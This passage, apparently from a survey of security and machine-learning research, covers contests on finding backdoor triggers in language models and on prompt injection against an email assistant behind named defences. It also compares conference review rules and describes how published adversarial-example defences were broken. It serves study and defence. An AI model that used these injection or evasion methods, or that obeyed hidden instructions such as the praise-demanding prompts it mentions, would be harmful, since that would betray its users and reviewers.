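The two best teams narrowed the search in the same way. A language model stores each token as a list of numbers, and all five models had started with the same lists. Training with a trigger should change the lists for the trigger's tokens more than most other lists. By comparing the models, TML cut the candidates for four of the five models to between 33 and 62 tokens. Fifty candidates can form about 300 million strings of five tokens, few enough for a guided random search.

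The contest showed that these backdoors could be found, but under conditions that made the search unusually easy. A company that has downloaded one suspicious model does not have four related models to compare it with. Rando and colleagues pointed this out and asked for methods that work without the related models. They had also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although 5% had been enough in earlier work.

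The scoring accepted any string that did as much harm as the planted trigger. For one model, TML found a string that worked better than the organizers' trigger and shared no tokens with it. This is a useful discovery about the model, but a defender who removed that string's effect might leave the original backdoor in place.

The organizers paid for computing time for all five teams that asked, mostly undergraduates, and two of the three winning teams depended on it. All three winners attended the conference. But the organizers thought they had got little in return for their work and doubted that the findings had helped research much. They asked whether a different format would serve the field better.

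### Attacking an email assistant at SaTML 2025

LLMail-Inject, one of four official contests at SaTML 2025, was about prompt injection. Contestants attacked an assistant, a language model that read a user's emails and could send messages on the user's behalf. They could only send the user an email, and had to use it to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products, published the results in *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

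The organizers told contestants which defences they faced, so these were adaptive attacks from the start, unlike those of 2017. The defences were:

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | A classifier looks for injections in the text |
| TaskTracker | A classifier checks the values inside the model for signs that it has left its task |
| Language model as judge | Another model assesses the text |
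| Spotlighting | The system marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions |
| Combination | All four together |

Each defence guarded two models, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3, in several scenarios. In some, the assistant read the attacker's email automatically, while in others the attacker first had to get the assistant to select it from the inbox. Each combination of scenario, model and defence was one level. As in the capture-the-flag contest, teams got extra points for solving a level early or solving one that few other teams solved.

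Between December 2024 and February 2025, 621 participants in 224 teams made 370,724 attempts. The top two teams solved 36 levels each, and the next two solved 35. The winner worked alone. The runners-up, from the security company Trend Micro, said their experience building prompt injection detectors had helped them early on. The organizers later released 208,095 different submissions from 839 participants, a total that apparently includes a second round.

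Contestants never saw the assistant's replies. The winner objected that a real attacker would first test an email on their own account. Not seeing the replies made the contest harder than a real attack, though the list of defences made it easier. A company therefore cannot use the success rate per attempt to estimate how often its own assistant would fail. The solved levels are firmer evidence, because in each one an attack got past a named defence.

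In the second round, which began on 13 March 2025, the organizers updated several defences and added a blocklist of successful emails and reworded versions of them. Such a list stops people from reusing old attacks, but it may fail against new ones. The image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested also failed against new attacks.

Contestants can win without explaining their strategies. When Microsoft asked the top four teams about theirs, one winner revealed little except that he had approached the task "like solving a puzzle". The submissions may be more useful to researchers than the ranking, because anyone can study them and test a new defence against them. However, even a defence that stops them all has been tested only against attacks aimed at other defences.

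### The 2026 contests

SaTML's *Competition Track* describes the four contests accepted for its Munich meeting. In one, part of a project funded by the European Space Agency, contestants looked for tampered summaries of texts about space and for hidden triggers in models that forecast a spacecraft's measurements. In PET-ARENA, contestants attacked a database that is supposed to answer questions about groups of people without revealing anything about individuals.

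Contestants in AgentCTF built AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, including other agents. The tasks came from publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, according to Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026). This makes them realistic, but an agent's language model may have been trained on descriptions of the same flaws. Success would then be weaker evidence that the agent could find a new one.

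Anti-BAD was closer to the needs of someone who has downloaded a suspicious language model. Teams had to disable its backdoor without access to the training data or knowledge of the trigger. The score was the geometric mean of two percentages, one for how well the defence suppressed the backdoor and one for how useful the model remained:

score = √(suppression × usefulness)

A defence that achieves 80% on both backdoor suppression and model usefulness scores 80. A defence that suppresses the backdoor completely but leaves the model only 36% useful scores 60, whereas an ordinary average would give 68. A defence that leaves the model useless scores zero.

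The winning team, AIST_ICT, had an overall score of 90.98, according to the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026). It scored above 90 on five of the six tasks but only 76.21 on one of the two multilingual tasks, a weakness that a single ranking would not have shown. The runner-up scored 68.33 on that task.

Some of the rules addressed problems of earlier contests. In the final phase, a defence had to run within 24 hours on one graphics card, which kept the computation low enough for others to use the methods. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* also required the top three teams to hand over their code and a detailed report on their method, so they could not keep it to themselves.

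## What reviewers are asked to judge at security and machine learning conferences

At a conference, a few volunteer reviewers decide whether a paper's evidence is good enough, using criteria that the organizers publish each year. Reviewers at all seven main conferences look for new and correct work. The conferences' 2026 rules differ mostly on whether the work has to matter to a real system and on what authors must submit besides the paper.

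### The criteria

CCS judges papers on their importance to practical security and privacy, novelty, quality of execution and presentation, according to its *Call for Papers*. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* lists originality, relevance, correctness and clarity as criteria. The *Call for Papers* for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy invites new research on any aspect of the subject but, like the one for CCS, requires theoretical papers to make a convincing case for their relevance to practice.

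NDSS is the strictest about subject matter. A sub-committee looks at papers that may not fit and can reject them without review. Its examples of poor fit include papers that contribute mainly to AI or machine learning, and mathematical proofs without an implementation. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize a theory paper for lacking experiments. A proof that a certain kind of network resists every small change to a picture could be accepted at NeurIPS without experiments but rejected by NDSS without review.

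NeurIPS reviewers assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. ICML uses nearly the same list but calls the first two "soundness" and "presentation". Its reviewers rate each criterion from 1 to 4, then give the paper an overall score from 1 to 6. ICLR asks reviewers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the results support the claims, and how much the work adds to what the community knows.

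"Significance" at a machine learning conference and "importance" at CCS are different standards. To earn a 5 at ICML, a technically solid paper needs a high impact on at least one area of AI, or a moderate to high impact on several. An attack could meet that standard by revealing something about how networks learn, even if no criminal would use it. At CCS the same attack has to matter to people who protect computers.

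### How the security conferences review

All four security conferences have two submission deadlines a year and reject the weakest papers early. Their other rules for 2026 vary more.

| | IEEE symposium | USENIX Security | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of main text | 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Days for authors to answer reviews | 12 | 8 | 3 or 4 | 8 |
| Revisions a decision can require | None | Small changes | Minor | Minor or major |
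| Papers per author per deadline | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| When a rejected paper may return | A year after submission | Not the same year | Not the same year | Not the same year |
| Ethics section | Required | Required | Required if there are concerns | Optional |
| Code and data at submission | Strongly encouraged | Required, or a reason | Required, or a reason | Not required |

Revision rules matter a great deal for papers on defences. If NDSS reviewers like a defence but think its inventors tested it against attacks that were too weak, they can ask for a major revision and list the tasks, such as repeating the attack with 1,000 steps. NDSS accepts the paper if the authors complete the tasks satisfactorily. Authors had four weeks in both 2026 rounds. NDSS is keeping major revisions for 2027, but its tentative summer schedule allows only three weeks. CCS allows only minor additions, such as a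 small experiment.

USENIX abolished major revisions for 2026. Reviewers can still accept a paper on condition that it is changed within two weeks, but they can only require changes that are very unlikely to make them less enthusiastic about it. Reviewers who doubt a proposed defence therefore cannot require a serious new attack on it as a condition of acceptance, because the attack might succeed. They have to reject the paper or accept it with the doubt unresolved.

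The IEEE symposium instead accepts or rejects each paper as submitted, then publishes every accepted paper with a summary of up to 500 words that gives the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors may publish a reply of the same length. If they fix a problem, a reviewer removes it from the list of concerns. A reader of an accepted paper on a defence may therefore learn that the reviewers doubted its evaluation, but only if the reviewers noticed the weakness and the reader reads the summary.

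### How the machine learning conferences review

The three machine learning conferences each have one deadline a year. ICML has the lowest page limit of the seven. The table also draws on the NeurIPS and ICLR author instructions. A dash means no information.

| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of main text | 9 | 8 | 9, rising to 10 during discussion |
| Authors' replies | 10,000 characters per review, then discussion | Two turns of 5,000 characters, with a reviewer's reply between them | Any number of comments |
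| Revising the paper during review | No | – | Yes |
| Reviews open to the public | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors agree | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors agree | All papers |
| Ethics | Reviewers can call in ethics reviewers | Reviewers can call in ethics reviewers | Reviewers answer an ethics question on every paper |
| Code at submission | Encouraged | – | Encouraged |

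If ICLR reviewers doubt a defence, its author can run a stronger attack and add the result to the paper, though reviewers may ignore changes that make the paper very different from the original. At NeurIPS, the author can report the new result only in a reply, and reviewers still base their recommendations on the original paper. NeurIPS says this spares authors from rewriting papers in a hurry.

Public reviews also affect what happens to a paper after rejection. ICLR's reviewer guide includes a real review from an earlier conference as a good example of a recommendation to reject. The reviewer criticized the paper for relying on a workshop paper, pointing out that ICLR had rejected the conference version in 2018 after reviewers found serious problems. Anyone could look up those reviews. When a security conference rejects a defence because it was tested against too weak an attack, the next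 conference's reviewers normally do not find out, so SaTML asks authors to attach their old reviews.

### What an attack paper has to show

CCS and USENIX give extra instructions for papers on the security of machine learning. Both ask for a threat model that covers who the attacker is, which parts of the system they can reach, how general the attack is, and how practical it is. CCS requires this in its machine learning track unless authors justify leaving it out. It also asks for scenarios that could occur in practice and attacks that work on more than one model.

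CCS excludes papers that merely collect examples or report trial and error. A typical case would be a list of fifty prompts that made one chatbot misbehave. The company might soon change the chatbot, and readers would have learned nothing they could apply to another model. A paper that explained why the prompts worked and predicted which other models would fail would have a better chance. Both conferences also exclude work on robustness to accidental noise. If a self-driving car's classifier fails in fog, for example, that is a security problem only if somebody can cause the failure deliberately.

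The general criteria at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR do not mention attackers. Reviewers can still object to an unrealistic attacker, for example when a paper's experiments do not support the danger it claims. But a paper that claims only to have found a surprising property of neural networks does not need a plausible attacker. Szegedy and colleagues' discovery that invisible changes fool image classifiers was interesting because it revealed such a property. Under the current CCS rules, they would also have had to explain who would make such changes and why.

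USENIX invites replication papers, which confirm, refute or refine earlier results, so a paper that re-tests an existing defence and breaks it has an obvious place there. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but the result must contradict a widely held belief and change how researchers approach an important question. Few researchers would now be surprised if another defence failed, so a careful re-test could be correct and useful but still fail to meet these criteria.

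Authors can avoid that standard by submitting under the "general" category, where NeurIPS counts new insights from evaluating existing methods as original work. They would do better to explain why a whole family of defences fails than to report another broken defence. Neither category requires them to propose a fix.

### What a defence paper has to show

CCS asks for "principled defenses with clear justification" and tests that match the threat model. It does not explicitly require authors to try an adaptive attack, but the threat model usually makes one necessary. If the attacker knows about the defence, testing only with attacks designed before the defence existed does not match the threat model. Authors could instead assume an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, but they would then have to persuade security reviewers, most of whom learned Kerckhoffs's rule as students, that the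 attacker would stay ignorant.

ICLR tells reviewers that a lack of record results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper, and ICML tells them to judge soundness separately from impact, although people sometimes accuse machine learning reviewers of caring only about the best score on a standard test. Reviewers still often have to compare a new method with earlier ones. In ICLR's example of a negative review, the reviewer asked whether the authors had tuned the older method properly, why they had run so few trials, and whether the differences were statistically significant.

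These are good questions for most papers, but a defence can do well on all of them and still be worthless. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, looked far better than competing defences until Engstrom and colleagues ran a longer search for adversarial examples. More trials and better-tuned competitors would not have exposed the problem, because the attack used in the original tests was too weak.

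ICLR reviewers may ask for further experiments if these are limited in scope and check results already in the paper. Running the same attack for longer clearly qualifies. Designing a new attack for an unusual defence might take months, so authors could reasonably object that the reviewer was asking for a second paper. Security reviewers would be more likely to consider the first paper incomplete without the new attack.

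The conferences also differ in which earlier attacks they expect authors to address. Many attacks first appear as preprints, often within weeks of the defence they break. ICLR does not require authors to compare their work with papers available only as preprints. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike, but for 2026 it does not reject a paper because of how it compares with work that appeared online after 1 March. USENIX expects authors to discuss all related work they are aware of. An ICLR author could therefore leave out a four-month-old preprint that breaks a similar defence without violating the rules, although a reviewer who had read it would probably bring it up.

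### Code and disclosure

USENIX requires authors to share the code and data needed to evaluate a paper when they submit it, and to keep them public after acceptance. Authors may withhold something for a good reason, such as to stop criminals from using an attack before defences are in place. CCS has a similar rule. In its second 2026 round, authors had three extra days to finish their online files and could not change them after that. Authors who later discover that the files and the paper do not match must withdraw the paper.

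Sharing code early lets a suspicious reviewer attack the defence directly, although reviewers with many papers to read will rarely have time. Some conferences also have a separate committee that checks code after acceptance. At NDSS this check is optional, and papers that pass get badges on their first page and a two-page appendix describing the material (NDSS). Under NDSS's *Call for Artifacts*, papers still under major revision are also eligible.

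A badge on a defence paper is easy to misread, because it shows that the inventors reported their experiment accurately, not that the defence withstands strong attacks. CCS's committee, for example, checks whether the code runs and whether it reproduces the main results. If the inventors used a weak attack, their code will reproduce the results of that attack, though others can then use the code to test a stronger one.

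The security conferences also have detailed rules on telling companies about flaws. USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, and may reject a paper if they haven't done so by submission and give no convincing reason. If a flaw affects many companies, USENIX suggests reporting it through a coordinating organization such as the US government's CISA, which could suit a jailbreak that works on a dozen language models. CCS follows USENIX's ethics policy. The IEEE symposium strongly recommends disclosure before submission but allows it until authors reply to reviews, about three months later. NDSS accepts a plan for disclosure.

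NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the procedures of the system's owner. Its ethics reviewers comment on papers that other reviewers flag. They cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. USENIX asks more of authors at the outset, requiring every paper to have an appendix that identifies who might suffer from the research or its publication, what the authors did to reduce the harm, and why they decided to go ahead. Approval from a university ethics board is not enough, because USENIX does not expect such boards to understand security research well.

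### One submission under both sets of rules

Suppose a team trains an email assistant's language model to ignore instructions hidden in messages. They test it on 1,000 emails containing prompt injections from three earlier papers. Before the training, 400 of the attacks succeed, and afterwards only 20 do. The assistant's score on ordinary tasks falls from 81% to 80%. The team uses one model and trains it once. To show the danger is real, they also send an injection to their own account on a commercial assistant, which forwards their invoices to an outside address. They have not told the company, and they plan to release their code after publication.

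The paper would probably count as relevant at USENIX Security, since it has an obvious attacker and an affected system. But the chairs could reject it without review because the team has not shared its code or explained why not. Reviewers might also reject it because the company does not know about the flaw. The ethics appendix would have to cover the live test, including any cost to the company and any breach of its terms of service. The team kept the risk to other customers low by using its own account.

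If the team fixed all this, reviewers would turn to the 2%. All the test emails are older than the defence, so nobody wrote them to defeat it. Even without a cleverer attack, a criminal can try more than once. If each reworded email had an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one of 50 would work is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The tries would not be fully independent, since a defence that stops one version may stop similar ones. An attacker who learned from failures might also need far fewer tries. Either way, a security reviewer would want to know how many emails the attacker can send and whether the company would notice. A CCS reviewer would add that one model is too few to show that the method generalizes.

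At NeurIPS, reviewers would more likely start by asking how the method differs from earlier ways of training models to resist injections. They might also ask why it works, whether it works on other models, and whether the one-point drop in usefulness would disappear if the team repeated the training. A reviewer who knew the literature on attacks could object that the experiments do not support the title's claim to "stop" prompt injection. NeurIPS's criteria allow this objection because they require claims to be well supported, but they do not prompt reviewers to raise it.

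The team's choice of category would also affect what reviewers ask for. NeurIPS has a category for "use-inspired" work, where authors must start from a real need and compare their method with common approaches that do not use machine learning. Here an obvious comparison is a fixed rule, of the kind Köpf describes, that the assistant may never send attachments to an unknown address. A security reviewer would probably suggest the same comparison. If the team submitted under "general" instead, reviewers would have less reason to ask for it, and reviewers cannot change a paper's category.

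Suppose the team then runs an adaptive attack and finds that 35% of injections succeed. At ICLR they could revise the paper to say that the defence stops old attacks and hinders new ones. NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, so admitting this should not count against the paper. But reviewers who thought the original just good enough might find the revised claim too modest. An author who expects this has a reason not to look very hard for a better attack.

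### How reviewing works in practice

Organizers of the security conferences say they care about practice, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that few accepted papers on attacks and defences at these conferences included a test on a real system. Those papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so they cannot show whether compulsory threat models have changed which papers are accepted.

Researchers disagree about where reviewers go wrong. Carlini complained that they accept bad defences, while *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that they are hard on defences and too easy on unrealistic attacks. Both could be right, since reviewers who are suspicious of defences in general may still lack the time or skill to find the flaw in a particular one. Both complaints are the opinions of people who write and review such papers, not measurements. The new rules on plausible attackers address the complaint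 about unrealistic attacks much more directly than the one about bad defences.

Each year, the NeurIPS chairs run randomized experiments on the conference's review process with approval from an ethics board, and in 2026 they are studying how reviewers use language models. The security conferences' calls mention no comparable programme. NDSS has considered a task force that would read reviews across many papers and check that they give concrete advice, separate opinion from demonstrable faults, and cite earlier work when they dispute a claim of novelty.

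During reviewing for ICLR 2026, somebody exploited a software flaw to collect the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. According to ICLR, the organizers froze the discussion, assigned new area chairs and restored every score to its value before authors had replied. The new chairs had to estimate how each discussion would have ended. An author who had persuaded a sceptical reviewer to raise a score by testing a stronger attack therefore lost the increase and needed the new chair to find the experiment equally convincing.

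Prompt injection has also become a problem for reviewing. An author can hide an instruction in a paper, such as white text telling a language model to praise the work, in case a reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot. USENIX and CCS may reject such papers without review, and ICML checks submissions with detectors. In February 2026, ICML made an exception for hidden prompts meant only to reveal whether a reviewer used a language model.

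The conferences also struggle to find enough reviewers. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer from among themselves for each paper, and people who submit four or more papers must help with the reviewing (ICML). At ICLR, anyone with three or more papers must review at least six. According to ICLR, about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author serving as a reviewer. For 2027, it will let each author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review.

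That limit could affect security researchers who want to publish at ICLR. Under the 2026 rules, people qualified to review if they had published at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML, or in an equivalent journal. If ICLR keeps that definition, a professor with twenty papers at USENIX Security and none in machine learning will not qualify, even to review a paper on prompt injection. Her group would need a co-author from machine learning to submit more than one paper.

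## Published defences that were later broken

Reviewers in both security and machine learning have accepted defences that did not work. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published defensive distillation in 2016, AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024, and other researchers broke all three. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted about 20 defences between 2018 and 2020 that lost most or all of their claimed robustness when re-tested. Many of the defences blocked the usual method of searching for adversarial examples, and their inventors wrongly concluded that few such examples remained.

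### Defensive distillation

Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all classes j

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If "cat" has a logit of 5 and "dog" has 0, the probability of "cat" is 99.3% at a temperature of 1 and 51.2% at 100.

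Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the temperature setting for defence. They trained a network at a high temperature and used it to label the training pictures with probabilities, so that a badly written 7 might be labelled 60% "7" and 40% "1". They then trained a second network of the same design on these labels, at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 for use. They expected the second network to learn a smoother function, so that small changes to a picture would affect its output less.

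The test used 100 handwritten digits and 100 small colour photographs. The attack tried to make the model misclassify each picture as each of the nine other classes, and could change up to 112 pixels or colour values per picture.

| Training temperature | Attacks that succeeded, digits | Attacks that succeeded, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
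| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might do better, but they saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of distillation. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a note dated 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient.

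The first refutation, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), appeared online the same month. Carlini and Wagner slightly modified the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. Against the distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels, so the distilled network was no harder to fool.

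A fuller refutation, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), followed in August and appeared at the IEEE symposium in 2017. It presented three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change, and all three succeeded on every picture. Distillation forced the attacker to make larger changes, raising their average overall size on the photographs from 0.33 to 0.60. But spread evenly over a colour picture 32 pixels square, a change of 0.60 alters each value by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps, which few people would notice.

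### Why distillation seemed to work

Papernot and colleagues had calculated that a higher temperature makes the gradient smaller if the logits stay the same. But softmax divides the logits by the temperature, so during training the network learns to make them larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the ten logits for each digit. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. The logits stay large when the temperature returns to 1.

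The four-pixel classifier shows what this does to an attack. Its weights are 2, −3, 1 and −2, and the cat (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) has a score of 0.5, which makes the probability of "cat" 62%. To give the same probabilities during training at a temperature of 100, the classifier would need weights of 200, −300, 100 and −200. In use, at a temperature of 1, the cat would then score 50. The attacker wants to know how strongly each pixel affects the probability p of "cat":

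slope for pixel i = wᵢ × p × (1 − p)

The ordinary classifier's slope for the first pixel is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.47. For the distilled one, 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the slope should be about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. But a computer using 32-bit numbers keeps only about seven digits, so it rounds p to exactly 1 and computes a slope of 0 for every pixel. The attack then stops because it has no direction to follow.

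Multiplying every weight by 100 does not change the sign of any score, so all the adversarial examples still exist. The altered picture (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) now scores −30 instead of −0.3, and the answer is still "dog". An attacker can find this picture by dividing the score by 100 before computing the probability, or by following the score instead of the probability.

Papernot and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 photographs, compared with 8 for the network without distillation. They interpreted this as evidence of a smoother network and mistook it for a sign that the defence worked.

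Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment with one of their new attacks and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change an attacker needed. They could not explain why dividing the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work.

They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradient. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, required the wrong class to win by a wide margin, and tried them on the distilled one. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all such examples carried over once the margin between the logits reached 20. The distilled network required a margin of 40, so distillation made this attack harder but didn't stop it.

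The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* records that Papernot and colleagues later extended distillation to deal with the numerical problems. The original paper gave the attacker full access to the network, as is usual in security research, but its evaluation still failed because it used an older attack that nobody had adapted to the defence.

### AI-Guardian and Sabre

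The inventors of AI-Guardian claimed that it resisted 98% of attacks. According to *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), a new attack reduced this to 8% under the same threat model, and the inventors agreed that the attack worked. The re-test was also an experiment in using GPT-4 as a research assistant. A person decided what to try, and GPT-4 carried out the work.

The original paper claimed robustness even to changes of almost unlimited size, a warning sign that a reviewer could have noticed without running any code. With no limit, an attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so every classifier should fail. If accuracy stays high in such a test, the search for adversarial examples is not working properly.

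Sabre's problem was harder to spot from the paper alone. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found a mistake in the program that the inventors had used to test their defence. The mistake hid the useful gradient from the attack. The inventors responded by changing the defence, and Carlini broke each new version:

| Version of Sabre | What Carlini changed | Accuracy under attack |
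|---|---|---|
| Original | One line of code | 0% |
| With a new component not described in the paper | One more line | Below an ordinary baseline |
| Changed again | Switched off one line during the attack | 0% |
| Many changes undone and new components added | Added a minus sign to one setting of the attack | Broken |

Reviewers can hardly be expected to find one wrong line in a large program, although Carlini thought the published results already showed clear signs of a failed search. Public code made it possible to find the cause. The symposium's reviewers had approved only the first version of Sabre, so anyone who cited its acceptance in support of the repaired defence was relying on a review of an earlier version.

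### The nine defences at ICLR 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attackers without offering a proof. Examining the full set is better evidence of the conference's standards than breaking one defence at a time, since critics may pick the weakest. The study left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. One of the nine papers was about detecting adversarial examples, and its inventors did not intend their method as a defence, though they had argued that it was hard to evade.

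Seven of the nine defences relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that their design made the gradient useless to an attacker. They did this in three ways.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step such as the pixel rounding in the four-pixel classifier. The attacker can compute the score with the rounding but ignore the rounding when working out which way to change each pixel. The slopes are then 2, −3, 1 and −2 again, which are slightly wrong for the rounded classifier but good enough to find an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues called this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

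A defence that acts at random produces a stochastic gradient. Suppose the classifier ignores each pixel with probability one half. On each try, the slope for the first pixel is 2 if the classifier uses the pixel and 0 if it ignores it, so an attacker who looks only once may conclude that the pixel does not matter. The average over many tries is 1, which points in the right direction. Averaging ten tries at each step was enough to defeat one of the real defences.

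A defence that runs a long chain of computations before classifying can make the gradient vanish or explode. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks to about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of its original size, and if each step doubles it, it becomes too large to use. An attacker can sometimes avoid the chain by searching only among pictures that the chain would leave unchanged. The approximation used for shattered gradients can also help.

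| Inventors | Method | Gradient | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues | Turn each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Crop, compress or rebuild the picture | Shattered | Over 60% | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Compare the picture with its neighbours inside the network | Shattered | – | 5% |
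| Dhillon and colleagues | Randomly switch off parts of the network | Stochastic | – | 0% |
| Xie and colleagues | Randomly resize the picture and add a border | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| Song and colleagues | Move the picture towards more typical ones | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Samangouei and colleagues | Replace the picture with a similar generated one | Vanishing | Over 95% at best | 55% |
| Madry and colleagues | Adversarial training | Useful | – | 47% |
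| Na and colleagues | Adversarial training in two stages | Useful | 16% | 15% |

The defences' designers used different image datasets and different limits on the attacker, so the rows are not a ranking. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the threat model in its own paper, so that nobody could dismiss a break as unfair.

Some of the original tests were very weak. Dhillon and colleagues let the attacker take only one step along a gradient that changed at random. Xie and colleagues considered a stronger attack that averaged over many random sizes and borders, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues later carried out that attack, and it succeeded every time.

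Buckman and colleagues had also combined their encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one. A reviewer could have suspected a problem from the paper's own figures, because adversarial examples made for a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

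The defence by Samangouei and colleagues survived in part because it works imperfectly. It replaces each picture with the closest one that a picture-generating network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among these generated pictures. A perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged, but the real one alters them slightly, which often makes the attack fail.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

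Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether these attacks were strong enough, they chose 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each based on a different idea, and got past all of them. They did not drop any defences after seeing the results.

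The table gives results for six of the 13, with one of them tested in two forms.

| Defence | Original result | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1% accuracy | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd, a detector | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifiers, colour pictures | – | Every attack succeeded |
| Sparse Fourier transform, digits | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | About 15 changed pixels enough for a typical digit |
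| A new training loss | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |

Two of these defences hindered attacks by accident, as distillation had. The new training loss produced a top logit near 0 and others near −200, which reminded Tramèr and colleagues of distilled networks. Dividing the logits by a constant was less effective than it had been against distillation, lowering accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The attack succeeded when they ignored the probabilities and moved the network's internal values towards those typical of another class.

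The defence based on error-correcting codes combined several networks, and its implementation effectively computed log(exp(y)). This equals y in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic exp(−200) rounds to 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Removing the unnecessary exponential and logarithm restored the gradient and broke the defence.

Its inventors also misread a sign that the attack they tested against was too weak. They reported almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full brightness range, and took the fall in accuracy as evidence of real robustness. But an attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, and with ten equally common classes, no classifier can get more than 10% of identical squares right. Any accuracy above 10% could only mean that the attack had failed to find changes that would have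 fooled the classifier.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence was designed to make the gradient useless to attackers. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and the two largest values are 3.0 and 2.9, a tiny change to the picture can raise the second to 3.1 and switch off the first, so the output jumps. The gradient describes only the small area between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues found the general direction in which to change the picture by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies at each of 100 steps. The original tests of the defence used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps.

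The Odds are Odd detects attacks by adding random noise to a picture and checking whether the logits change unusually. Many standard attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the picture so close to the boundary that noise can change the label back. Others keep going and make the network far more certain than it is about ordinary pictures. Both leave a trace. To avoid both, Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary picture x* of another class and imitated its logits:

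minimize size(z(x′) − z(x*))² over x′, with x′ within e of the original picture

This method fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks. When the search also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. It had the same weakness as the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated at AISec in 2017, because it recognized traits of particular attacks.

The generative classifiers were so complicated that the ordinary attack failed. But on handwritten digits, an attacker could usually succeed just by resubmitting an unaltered picture, because the defence used random numbers and misclassified such a picture 5 to 10% of the time. Submitting it 45 times gave at least a 90% chance of one or more wrong answers.

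All but one of the groups that proposed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the original tests were inadequate, not that the ideas behind the defences were worthless. Their attacks used existing techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences. This is a problem for reviewers, who can easily check that a paper includes an adaptive attack but need much more time to judge whether it is a good one.

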